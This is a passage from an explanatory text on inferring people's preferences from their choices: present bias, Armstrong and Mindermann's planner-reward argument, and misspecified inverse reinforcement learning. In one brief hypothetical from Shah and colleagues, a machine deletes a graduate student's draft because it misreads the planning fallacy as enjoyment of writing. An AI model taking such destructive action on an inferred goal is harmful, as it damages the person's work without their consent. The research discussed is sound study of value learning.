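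With a realistic amount of data, rather than perfect data, β and δ are hard to separate because they have nearly the same effect. For example, β = 0.8 with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.84 with δ = 0.905 both give the next period a weight of 0.76. The period after that gets 0.72 from the first pair and 0.69 from the second. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely, but not β and δ separately. They explain that exclusion restrictions make poor use of preference reversals, the only thing that distinguishes present bias from ordinary impatience.

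The scan example comes from Fang and Wang (2010), who studied women's decisions about mammograms in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*. They used a model in which people may be partly naive, and found evidence of both present bias and naivety. However, Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, found that the proof behind the method was incorrect and incomplete. Fang and Wang had claimed that the model was "generically" identified, but a model can meet their definition even if data never identify it. The flawed proof doesn't make the estimates wrong. Abbring and colleagues think that the model may still be identified, but their proof covers only sophisticated people.

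Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, recovers both factors and the utilities of a sophisticated person from how choices change over time in a problem with a fixed end. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, use an action that ends the problem, and their results also cover naive people. They don't need to set any option's utility to zero, which matters for giving advice, but they do assume that utilities stay the same from one period to the next.

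### Why doing things late proves little

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that, without further assumptions, we can't infer present bias from how late people leave things. In the paper's model, someone has to do a task, such as paying a parking fine, before a deadline. How much of a nuisance the task is varies from day to day, with a fresh draw each day from the same distribution. The observer knows exactly how likely the person is to do the task on each day if they haven't done it yet, but doesn't know the distribution.

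Whatever the person's β and δ, this probability never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, for any rising pattern and any values of β and δ, some distribution of daily costs would make a sophisticated person produce exactly that pattern, and some distribution would do the same for a fully naive person. The pattern alone therefore cannot identify β or δ, or show whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

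Even a consistent person may wait for a better day, as some of Chebolu and Dayan's students may have waited for an interesting study. Take a task with two days left and a penalty of 10 for missing the deadline, and let δ = 1. Suppose the task costs a consistent person 2 on good days and 3 on bad ones, with equal probability. Waiting costs them 2.5 on average, so they do the task on day 1 if it is a good day and otherwise on day 2. Someone with β = 0.5 and the same costs would always wait, because tomorrow's 2.5 feels like 1.25. But if their costs are more widely spread, at 1 and 4, they behave exactly as the consistent person does, and their choices don't reveal the present bias.

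Researchers usually get round this by assuming a shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack simulated a consistent person (β = 1) with five days to do a task and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They then estimated β as an observer would who knew the exact probabilities, the mean and variance of the payoffs, and δ, but not the shape:

| Assumed shape | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
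| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 to 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 to 0.57 |

An observer who models choices between two options with softmax is assuming the logistic shape, and so would find substantial present bias in someone who has none. Most of the wrong shapes fitted the data so closely that the observer would have had no reason to suspect an error. More data might not help either, because in a variant with a naive person whose true β was 0.9, the estimates eventually moved further from the truth as the observer saw more days.

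The observer can learn more by also knowing how much the person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later. Near the deadline, this amount drops quickly if the person is waiting for a better day, and more slowly if they are waiting out of impatience. In the example above, an observer who knows these amounts and that δ = 1 can narrow β to between 0.82 and 1.28 with five days of data, and much further with twenty. If δ is unknown, even twenty days of data can't rule out a β of 0.84.

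### Varying the delay and offering commitments

Observing the same choice with a different delay helps, as the evening example shows. Suppose that on some nights the person has to queue in town for one step before the show. With k = 1, going out is now worth −2 + 12/3 = 2 under the first column and 3 + 2/3 = 3.67 under the third, so the person goes out on 1.8% or 8.8% of those nights respectively. An observer who knows k and α can combine the rate on those nights with the 12% from ordinary nights to work out whether the undiscounted total favours going out. If k is unknown, the observer also needs choices from at least one more delay.

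This works because the third column matches the first only when the show comes one step after the journey. In general, potentials that leave behaviour unchanged in one environment will change it in another, so observing the same person in several environments rules out more candidates. That assumes the person's rewards and way of planning stay the same across environments, which may not hold if the queue itself is unpleasant.

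Another way to vary the delays is to have the person make a binding choice, three days ahead, between going out and staying in. Under the first column, going out is worth −2/4 + 12/5 = 1.9, against 6/4 = 1.5 for staying in. Under the third column, going out is worth 3/4 + 2/5 = 1.15. The person in the first column therefore commits to going out 60% of the time, compared with 41% for the person in the third. The first person also reverses their preference as the evening approaches.

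Abbring and colleagues recommend basing estimates on choices like these, especially on people's willingness to restrict their own later options. Heidhues and Strack agree that a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who pays for such a restriction must be time-inconsistent. But refusing to pay proves little, even about sophisticated people. In the parking-fine model, sophisticated people never want an earlier deadline, because each extra day gives them another chance to pay the fine when doing so is little trouble. To detect naivety, an observer could offer contracts whose payoff depends on what the person later does, and see whether they mispredict their own behaviour.

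### Any goal fits some planner

In all of this the observer knows what kind of planner the person is, apart from a few parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that knowledge. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns reward functions into behaviour. All the person's biases belong to the planner.
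2. The observer sees only the behaviour. To be generous, suppose they know what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into exactly this behaviour.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair that fits. The right pair with everything reversed is also about as simple as the right pair.
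5. The right pair is more complicated than the absurd ones.
6. So an observer needs assumptions about people that no observation of behaviour can supply.

The third step works in the opposite direction from Magnac and Thesmar's result in economics. They fix the planner and find utilities that fit the behaviour, while Armstrong and Mindermann fix the reward and find a planner that does. The proof is trivial, since a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever its reward function.

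In the reversed pair, one person plans well and wants R, while the other wants the exact opposite and always does whatever serves their own goals worst. The two behave identically, so Harold's trip to the library is also consistent with his wanting to avoid getting his book and always doing what he least wants. In the softmax formula, changing the sign of both α and the reward function leaves exp(α · EU) unchanged.

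Extra environments can't separate pairs of goals and biases that fit the same behaviour, because the observer already knows the behaviour in every environment. If a helper accepts every pair that fits, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### Whether simplicity can pick the right pair

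Scientists prefer simpler theories when several fit the same data, but this preference doesn't rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour can generate that behaviour with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs consist of that program plus a few lines, which puts them close to the minimum. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the pair it reverses. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't change the result much.

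Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fifth step is a conjecture. They point out that the right pair must specify which choices are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, sometimes with their own earlier opinion, and centuries of work have produced no simple rule.

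These points show that the right pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, as the conjecture requires. That program must be enormous too. If people really do pursue goals in a biased way, the shortest program might describe just that. The same reasoning would count against the laws of physics, since a script listing everything that ever happens could replace them, but most physicists would still expect the laws to be the shorter description.

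This objection does not rule out the reversed pair, which would be close to the right pair in simplicity even if the right pair were the simplest, though how close is unclear. A simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits would make one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. But the proof shows only that the difference is small, and which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language.

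### What a catalogue rules out by assumption

An observer with a hand-written bias catalogue never considers most of these pairs. The table shows why.

| Planner | Reward function | What excludes the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Does whatever serves its goals worst | The true one, reversed | The catalogue requires α to be positive or zero |
| Follows a script whatever its goals | Zero everywhere | Planners in the catalogue respond to rewards, or choose at random |
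| Takes the best immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Only limits on the reward function |

The planner in the last row, which looks only one step ahead, is already in the catalogue as the planning cut-off C = 1. If the reward function can take any form, this planner can reproduce any behaviour, which would imply that the person wants exactly what they do. The restaurant studies rule this explanation out by assuming that people care about food and effort, and not about turning left at a particular corner.

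Armstrong and Mindermann call such exclusions *normative assumptions*. Ruling out the absurd pairs one at a time isn't enough, because they can be combined, using a script in some situations and immediate rewards in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann don't see a counterexample in people's ability to infer each other's goals and often agree about them. They conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

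Most people would accept that humans pursue their goals better than chance, so the reversed pair causes little trouble in practice. Pairs that differ only in whether they class a single item as a bias or a preference are harder to separate. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste. Someone may pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, and also after smelling the chocolate. We call the first effect a bias and the second a preference. We did not derive that judgement from anyone's purchases, and a catalogue of biases only records it. The entry for hyperbolic discounting rests on the same kind of judgement.

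Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose call is consistent with two opposite goals. She calls with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She may want to win the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better cards. If Alice were a program with accurately named variables, we could check whether it calculates card odds or studies Bob. We can't check a brain this way because nobody has labelled its variables. Watching her play other hands would usually show which goal she has, but only to someone who already assumes that she plays sensibly.

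Another suggestion is to compare what people do with what they approve of. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, points out that people discount the future less in what they say they want than in what they do. If the underlying goal is the same in both, the difference must come from bias. This comparison would help with Fred, who smokes but disapproves of it. But treating approval as evidence of goals requires a further assumption, because statements are also behaviour. An observer could equally conclude that Fred always acts rationally and says he wants to quit for the same sort of reason that a dishonest politician makes promises.

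Armstrong leaves open whether a system can learn people's goals. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for the system to learn to tell them apart, and it can then use everything people have written about their own minds. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences share so many brain processes that the examples don't generalise, and the system goes wrong wherever labels are missing. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories themselves would be poorly defined. Copying the way people understand each other might not work either, because that ability may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, and identifying it would require the understanding the system lacks.

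## What happens when the real bias is not in the catalogue

A bias catalogue rules out absurd explanations of what people do, but also any real failing that its author left out. For instance, none of the six parameters in Evans and his co-authors' online book represents habit. If someone orders the same lunch every day without thinking, an observer will still infer food preferences from the orders, but these may differ from the person's actual preferences.

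### Settling on the nearest wrong answer

Suppose this person values lunch A at 3 and lunch B at 2, but orders B 80% of the time out of habit. The observer's catalogue contains only softmax noise, with α = 1, and hyperbolic discounting. Both lunches arrive immediately, so discounting makes no difference, and the observer can adjust only the values to explain the orders. Under softmax choice, someone picks B 80% of the time if B is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more than A. The observer therefore infers that the person values B at 1.39 more than A, when the person values it at 1 less.

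The table shows how well a few hypotheses fit. The last column gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the log of the ratio of a choice's actual probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over the person's actual choices. It is zero for a perfect match.

| Hypothesis | Probability of B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A is better by 1 (true) | 27% | 0.61 |
| A and B are equally good | 50% | 0.19 |
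| B is better by 1 | 73% | 0.01 |
| B is better by 1.39 | 80% | 0 |

Each choice shifts the log odds between two hypotheses by, on average, the difference between their divergences. The shift is 0.60 per choice in favour of "B is better by 1" over the truth, so the odds favour it by about 400 to 1 after ten typical choices and about 10²⁶ to 1 after a hundred.

An observer with no initial leaning who considers every possible difference in value would also become steadily more certain. After 100 choices, it would be 95% sure that B is better by between 0.9 and 1.9. After 10,000, the range would narrow to between 1.34 and 1.44, but the estimate would be no closer to the truth.

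Statisticians have known about this behaviour since at least the 1960s. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior is eventually confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if all of them are false. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that, for a wide class of models, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

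Berk also found that the posterior may never settle. Suppose the person orders each lunch half the time, and the observer considers only "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1". Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the odds between them drift at random. After 100 orders, the odds will often favour one hypothesis by thousands to one, and a later run of orders can reverse them.

The observer's stated uncertainty can be wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If it is really 3, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, however many measurements there are.

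The calculation gives the observer no sign of the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward remains well defined when people don't choose as the model assumes, but may not be their real reward. A helper who trusted the inferred reward here would order B every day. The person would then get 2 a day, less than the 2.2 they average by following their habit without help.

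### A habit that looks like impatience

Now suppose the observer knows that the lunches are worth 3 and 2, and that A takes one step longer to arrive. The person still orders B 80% of the time. The observer can adjust only k:

2 − 3/(1 + k) = 1.39, so k ≈ 3.9

The observer concludes that the person is extremely impatient, even though the person doesn't discount at all. It gets the goal right this time only because it knew the goal in advance.

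Inferring the wrong cause leads to wrong predictions. If both lunches are ten steps further away, the observer calculates discounted values of 2/(1 + 10k) = 0.050 for B and 3/(1 + 11k) = 0.069 for A. Because these are nearly equal, it predicts that the person will choose A about 50% of the time, but with the habit the person chooses A only 20% of the time. A helper relying on this inference might suggest ordering further ahead, which would not break the habit.

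Seeing the distant choices wouldn't correct the error. When both lunches are that far away, A has the higher discounted value for every k, so no hypothesis in the catalogue gives B a probability above one half. If the observer sees equal numbers of near and distant choices, it settles on k ≈ 4.5 and still predicts about 50%. Comparing this prediction with the record would reveal the error, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

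An observer that didn't know the values would have no such clue, because the hypothesis "no discounting, and B is better by 1.39" would fit the near and distant choices perfectly. The observer could adjust the values to explain away the evidence that its catalogue is incomplete.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

An observer can predict people well while misunderstanding what they value, as the smoker in the first section showed. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of the days. An observer who understands the goal could be right every day, but even minor errors in its model of the person could bring its accuracy below 99%.

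Suppose the wrong hypothesis gives boring work a probability of 0.99 each day. The right hypothesis connects the work to the goal but describes the person's planning slightly wrongly, so it gives their actual behaviour a probability of only 0.9 each day. After 100 days, Bayes' rule favours the wrong hypothesis by about 14,000 to 1. If a short cut to the goal then becomes available, the observer will expect the person to ignore it and carry on with the boring work.

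Closer observation might reveal the goal, because people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans call this a reasonable objection, but point out that a similar hope failed in language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet programs that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better.

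Testing predictions in new situations would expose the mistake about the boring task, but it doesn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking then predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations. They think standard algorithms would fail to find his true values even with data from unlimited random experiments. The lunch example is similar, since "B is better by 1.39" predicts the orders correctly at every delay.

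### Which errors the standard models tolerate

People are too complicated for any behavioural model to be exactly right, except perhaps in very narrow settings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore asks whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. If so, misspecification may be manageable, but if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

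Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), works out exactly which errors three common models tolerate. In their analysis, the observer has unlimited data and may choose any reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the observer's model. The weaker of their two tests is whether the inferred reward has the same best plans as the true reward, and the stronger is whether it ranks all possible plans in the same order.

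| The observer assumes | Best plans are right | Whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | Only if the person plans perfectly | No guarantee |
| Softmax choice | If the best action is always the likeliest | Only if the person uses softmax choice, with any α |
| Maximum causal entropy | In some other cases, which have no simple description | Only if the person fits the model, with any noise level |

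(Softmax choice here means that the person values each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. Maximum causal entropy describes the planner in Reddy and colleagues' inverse soft Q-learning, who gets a bonus for keeping options open.)

In all three cases, the observer is safe exactly when the person behaves as the model would with a harmlessly altered reward function. For example, a person with a different α behaves as if all their rewards were multiplied by a constant, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. An observer who assumes perfect planning uses only which actions are best, so if the person's behaviour departs from the model at all, the observer gets the best actions wrong.

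The result for softmax choice is more encouraging. The Alignment Forum post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises the paper, gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Suppose the options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and they choose them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. A softmax observer with α = 1 correctly infers that the first option is best. But it also infers that the other two are equally good, so if the first became unavailable, it would have no basis for recommending one over the other.

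However, this guarantee mainly covers various kinds of random error, so it is little help with the systematic failings studied in this field. It requires the best action to be the most likely one in every state, but a systematic failing matters most when the person usually does something else. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the habitual diner, who orders B four times out of five, Fred, who smokes every day, or the naive gym member, who goes home.

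### When a tiny error reverses the advice

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions do, however small the error. The result holds for almost any environment in which actions affect what happens next, and for almost any sensible behavioural model with exponential discounting.

For example, suppose someone can stay at home, which is worth 0, or travel into town. Their choices show that going out is worth 1 to them, and they discount by a factor of 0.99 per step, but the observer thinks the factor is 0.98. The observer could infer either that the journey is worth 1 and being in town is worth 0, or that the journey is worth 148 and being in town is worth −150, because 148 − 0.98 × 150 = 1. If a helper uses the second pair of values with the person's true discount factor, it calculates that going out is worth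 148 − 0.99 × 150 = −0.5 and advises them to stay at home.

Mistaken probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 100 and −102, but the observer thinks their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. The observer then calculates an expected reward of about +1, when it is actually −1.

This analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this yes-or-no comparison with a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all plans alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They calculate this distance after removing differences that don't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping and overall scale. The negative results still hold under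 this measure. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

They also show that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to nearly opposite reward functions, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. This happens when people are almost indifferent. If A is better by 0.01, a softmax chooser with α = 1 picks it 50.25% of the time. If B is better by 0.01, the chooser picks A 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point reverses the ranking. The wrong choice would reduce the person's reward by only 0.01, though. The distance doesn't reflect the scale of the rewards, so a large distance doesn't always mean a serious loss.

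The town example is also less alarming than it looks, because it needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel out. If the observer knew that the journey was worth −2, it would infer a value of 3/0.98 = 3.06 for being in town, instead of the true 3/0.99 = 3.03. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. Their 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounters.

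### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, contains a pessimistic theorem and a reassuring one. The pessimistic theorem is about continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal. For any behavioural model and any record of actions, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as you like in every state and under every reward function, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest error possible. If the candidate rewards are unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

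A bias that barely changes the demonstrator's behaviour can still mislead the observer if it affects the choice the observer records. In the paper's example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward depends on a parameter θ. They prefer low numbers when θ is close to 0 and high numbers when it is close to 1. They follow the softmax rule, except that when θ is below 0.001, a tiny interval around the recorded number becomes a billion times as likely. The interval can be so narrow that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly changes. If the recorded number is close to 1, an observer who doesn't know about the exception will infer a high θ, although a θ below 0.001 explains the choice far better.

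Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way, because someone with a strange fondness for 0.95 would probably also like 0.951. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude such cases. Their reassuring theorem is:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's choices and the model's

The average divergence covers only the states that the person visits, under their true reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. If you plot the log of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla. Both the person and the model must satisfy the assumption, but Hong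 and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

It also fails for the habitual diner, who orders B with probability 80% whatever the lunches are worth. The theorem requires behaviour to respond to rewards, but here the curve is flat and c is zero.

Even where the assumption holds, the bound can allow a large error. For a softmax chooser with α = 1 and two options whose values differ by at most 3, c is about 0.045, so the squared error could be up to 44 times the divergence. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by false beliefs about what actions do. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is 80,000 times the error in the believed probabilities, so it allows a large divergence even when that error is small.

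Their experiments were much more encouraging than these bounds. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal of unknown value. Some of these people underestimated how often they would slip, as mentioned earlier, and others discounted the future too steeply. The observer assumed that they planned correctly apart from random noise. As their behaviour moved further from this model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionately.

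The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander when simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power. It also appeared when the researchers stopped training the pilots early, to represent people still learning to fly.

The earlier test based on ten real players gave a similar result, but its best model copied their behaviour. Someone who adds failings to a catalogue one at a time has no such direct way to get the behaviour right, and a new entry could improve the fit while making the inferred goal less accurate. For example, adding k to the lunch observer's model improves the fit when A is delayed but brings the model no closer to the real cause.

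The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and they measure error by the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can mislead. Multiplying every reward by ten moves a reward function a long way without changing which behaviour is best. A reward function with values near zero is also close to its negative, even though the two rank behaviour in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also find the strong log-concavity condition hard to interpret, and note that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often it holds.

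These differences explain much of the apparent conflict. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow almost any reward function, so a tiny error in a parameter can lead to inferring a bizarre one. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the inferred rewards could not include huge values that cancel out. The restaurant maps and mazes in this field are closer to those experiments, so getting k or the noise level slightly wrong will probably do limited harm.

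The situation is different when the person's real bias is missing from the catalogue. The lunch observer has only one unknown number to infer and still gets its sign wrong. This is consistent with the claim that small errors in the model have small effects, because the divergence of 0.61 in the table is large. But that claim is useful only to someone who knows that their model is nearly right.

The more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It allows the reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour to differ slightly from the true one, and proves that the learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual estimation error. But when the catalogue omits the real bias, the reward that fits the behaviour may be far from the true one. For the habitual diner,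 the two differ by 2.39 and point in opposite directions.

### People with two systems

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tested what happens when an observer overlooks inner conflict. In his model, a fast, automatic system 1 proposes an action, and a slower, deliberate system 2 can overrule it at a price. The person chooses the action that maximises

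r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is what system 1 wants most, and ψ is how hard it is to resist.

Suppose a dieter can have a doughnut or a kale smoothie. System 1 values them at 1 and 0, and system 2 at −1 and 1. The doughnut scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the dieter takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2. System 1 also discounts more steeply, with a discount factor of 0.6 per step compared with 0.99 for system 2. If the dieter chooses today what to have tomorrow, the temptation is therefore weaker, and they choose kale for any ψ up to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. If ψ is between 2 and 3.3, they commit to kale for tomorrow but take the doughnut today, much as a hyperbolic discounter might.

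Peysakhovich put such people on a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie, and set ψ to 5. Those who started near the doughnut ate it, and those who started far enough away walked round it to the kale. The observer received 50 noisy walks from each kind of person, along with the true discount rates. When it modelled these people as rational planners, it inferred that they liked doughnuts, because it had no other way to explain why anyone ate one. It would therefore give them a doughnut rather than nothing, which would leave them worse off by system 2's standards.

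Calling this harmful assumes that system 2's preferences are what the person really wants, an assumption Peysakhovich states openly. Favouring a hyperbolic discounter's earlier preferences over their later ones is the same kind of judgement.

Observers with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts. Other observers knew about the two systems but were wrong about whether system 1 was *naive* or *sophisticated*. A naive system 1 expects the person to follow its preferences from the next step onwards, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts what the person will do. People with a naive system 1 keep well away from the doughnut, and those with a sophisticated one pass one step away from it. An observer that assumed a sophisticated system 1 still ranked a naive person's preferences correctly. But an observer that assumed a naive system 1 when the person's was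 sophisticated reached the same wrong conclusion as one that assumed a rational planner. A catalogue that contains roughly the right bias may therefore not be enough.

Peysakhovich didn't test an observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting. Such an observer might have handled the doughnut case fairly well, since the behaviour is so similar. But he also cites evidence that the two systems conflict over risk, generosity and moral questions. These conflicts need not involve any delay, so a discount constant couldn't represent them.

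### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if the observer thinks someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid that action. They also mention a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Software that labels this as an ordinary action assumes that it reflects his values.

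*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the smaller and more expensive of two packs of peanuts. The shopper noticed only that pack, because it had flashy packaging. An observer who assumes they compared both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers simulated people crossing four grids with patches of lava, and gave the observer a wrong list of the routes each person could have chosen. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the observer's resulting plan was than the plan it would have made with the right list. The averages below cover 24 cases each:

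| Observer's list of options | Best option appears on | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Both lists | 0.04 |
| Too long | Both lists | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Both lists | −0.001 |
| Too long | Observer's list only | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | Observer's list only | 2.06 |

Negative regret means the observer's wrong list happened to help. If someone picks the best route without having seen the alternatives, an observer who thinks the person rejected those alternatives will be more confident in the right answer. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the observer's turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

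The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the observer's list. In one example, a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The observer imagines several shorter routes with less lava in place of the one the person rejected. It therefore infers that the person likes long walks and lava, when they actually dislike both. Errors this large were rare. The median regret was zero in every row, and a single case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of the last row's average.

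Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the lists at random, so the averages don't show how often real blind spots would mislead an observer. They did test one realistic blind spot on a fifth grid. People tend to assume that a route must end at a square called the "goal", but to the observer it was just one feature among several. The simulated person therefore overlooked a route that avoided all the lava, and took a long one that crossed some of it to reach the goal. The observer assumed the person had considered the safer route and turned it down, and its plan was worse by 0.67.

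## Ways of coping with an incomplete catalogue

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a gap in a bias catalogue could do harm. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes too late because the student, like many people, underestimated the work. An observer whose catalogue contains hyperbolic discounting but not this *planning fallacy* might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

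Nobody can list in advance every bias and mistake that affects people's choices. Instead of relying on a list, Shah and colleagues tried training a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, so its weights have to encode any bias the demonstrator has. Its layers are modelled on a standard method for computing the best policy. One layer computes the value of each possible move, the next keeps the highest, and the network repeats this ten times.

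Gradient descent can then adjust the weights, with the rewards fixed, until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's. It can also adjust the rewards while the weights stay fixed.

Adjusting both from a random start doesn't work, because of the reversed pair described earlier, in which a planner does its worst with the opposite reward function. Assuming that the demonstrator plans the same way on every map doesn't exclude this pair. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two algorithms, each with a further assumption:

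- In the first, the observer knows the rewards on some of the maps. It trains the network on those maps, freezes the weights, and infers the rewards on the others.
- In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, uses it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts weights and rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

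The tests used random grids of 196 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. There were six simulated demonstrators: a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. Each came with and without softmax noise. The observer received 8,000 policies, and the first algorithm also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

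To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned perfectly with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Averaging their results over the demonstrators gives:

| Observer | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network trained on perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
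| Network trained on softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Exact planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Without its near-optimal start, the second algorithm earned only 3%.

The first four rows use the same kind of network, and among them learning the planner did best on average. But Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network reduces performance more than learning the biases improves it. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, the exact planner earned 98%, compared with 87% and 88.5% for the two learning algorithms. It also beat both on every biased demonstrator without noise, although it did not account for the biases.

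The results with noise don't support that conclusion. The exact planner earned as little as 9% in those tests, much like the network trained on perfect planning, which suggests that the planner also treated the demonstrator as nearly perfect. A fairer comparison would have included an exact planner with its noise level fitted to the demonstrator.

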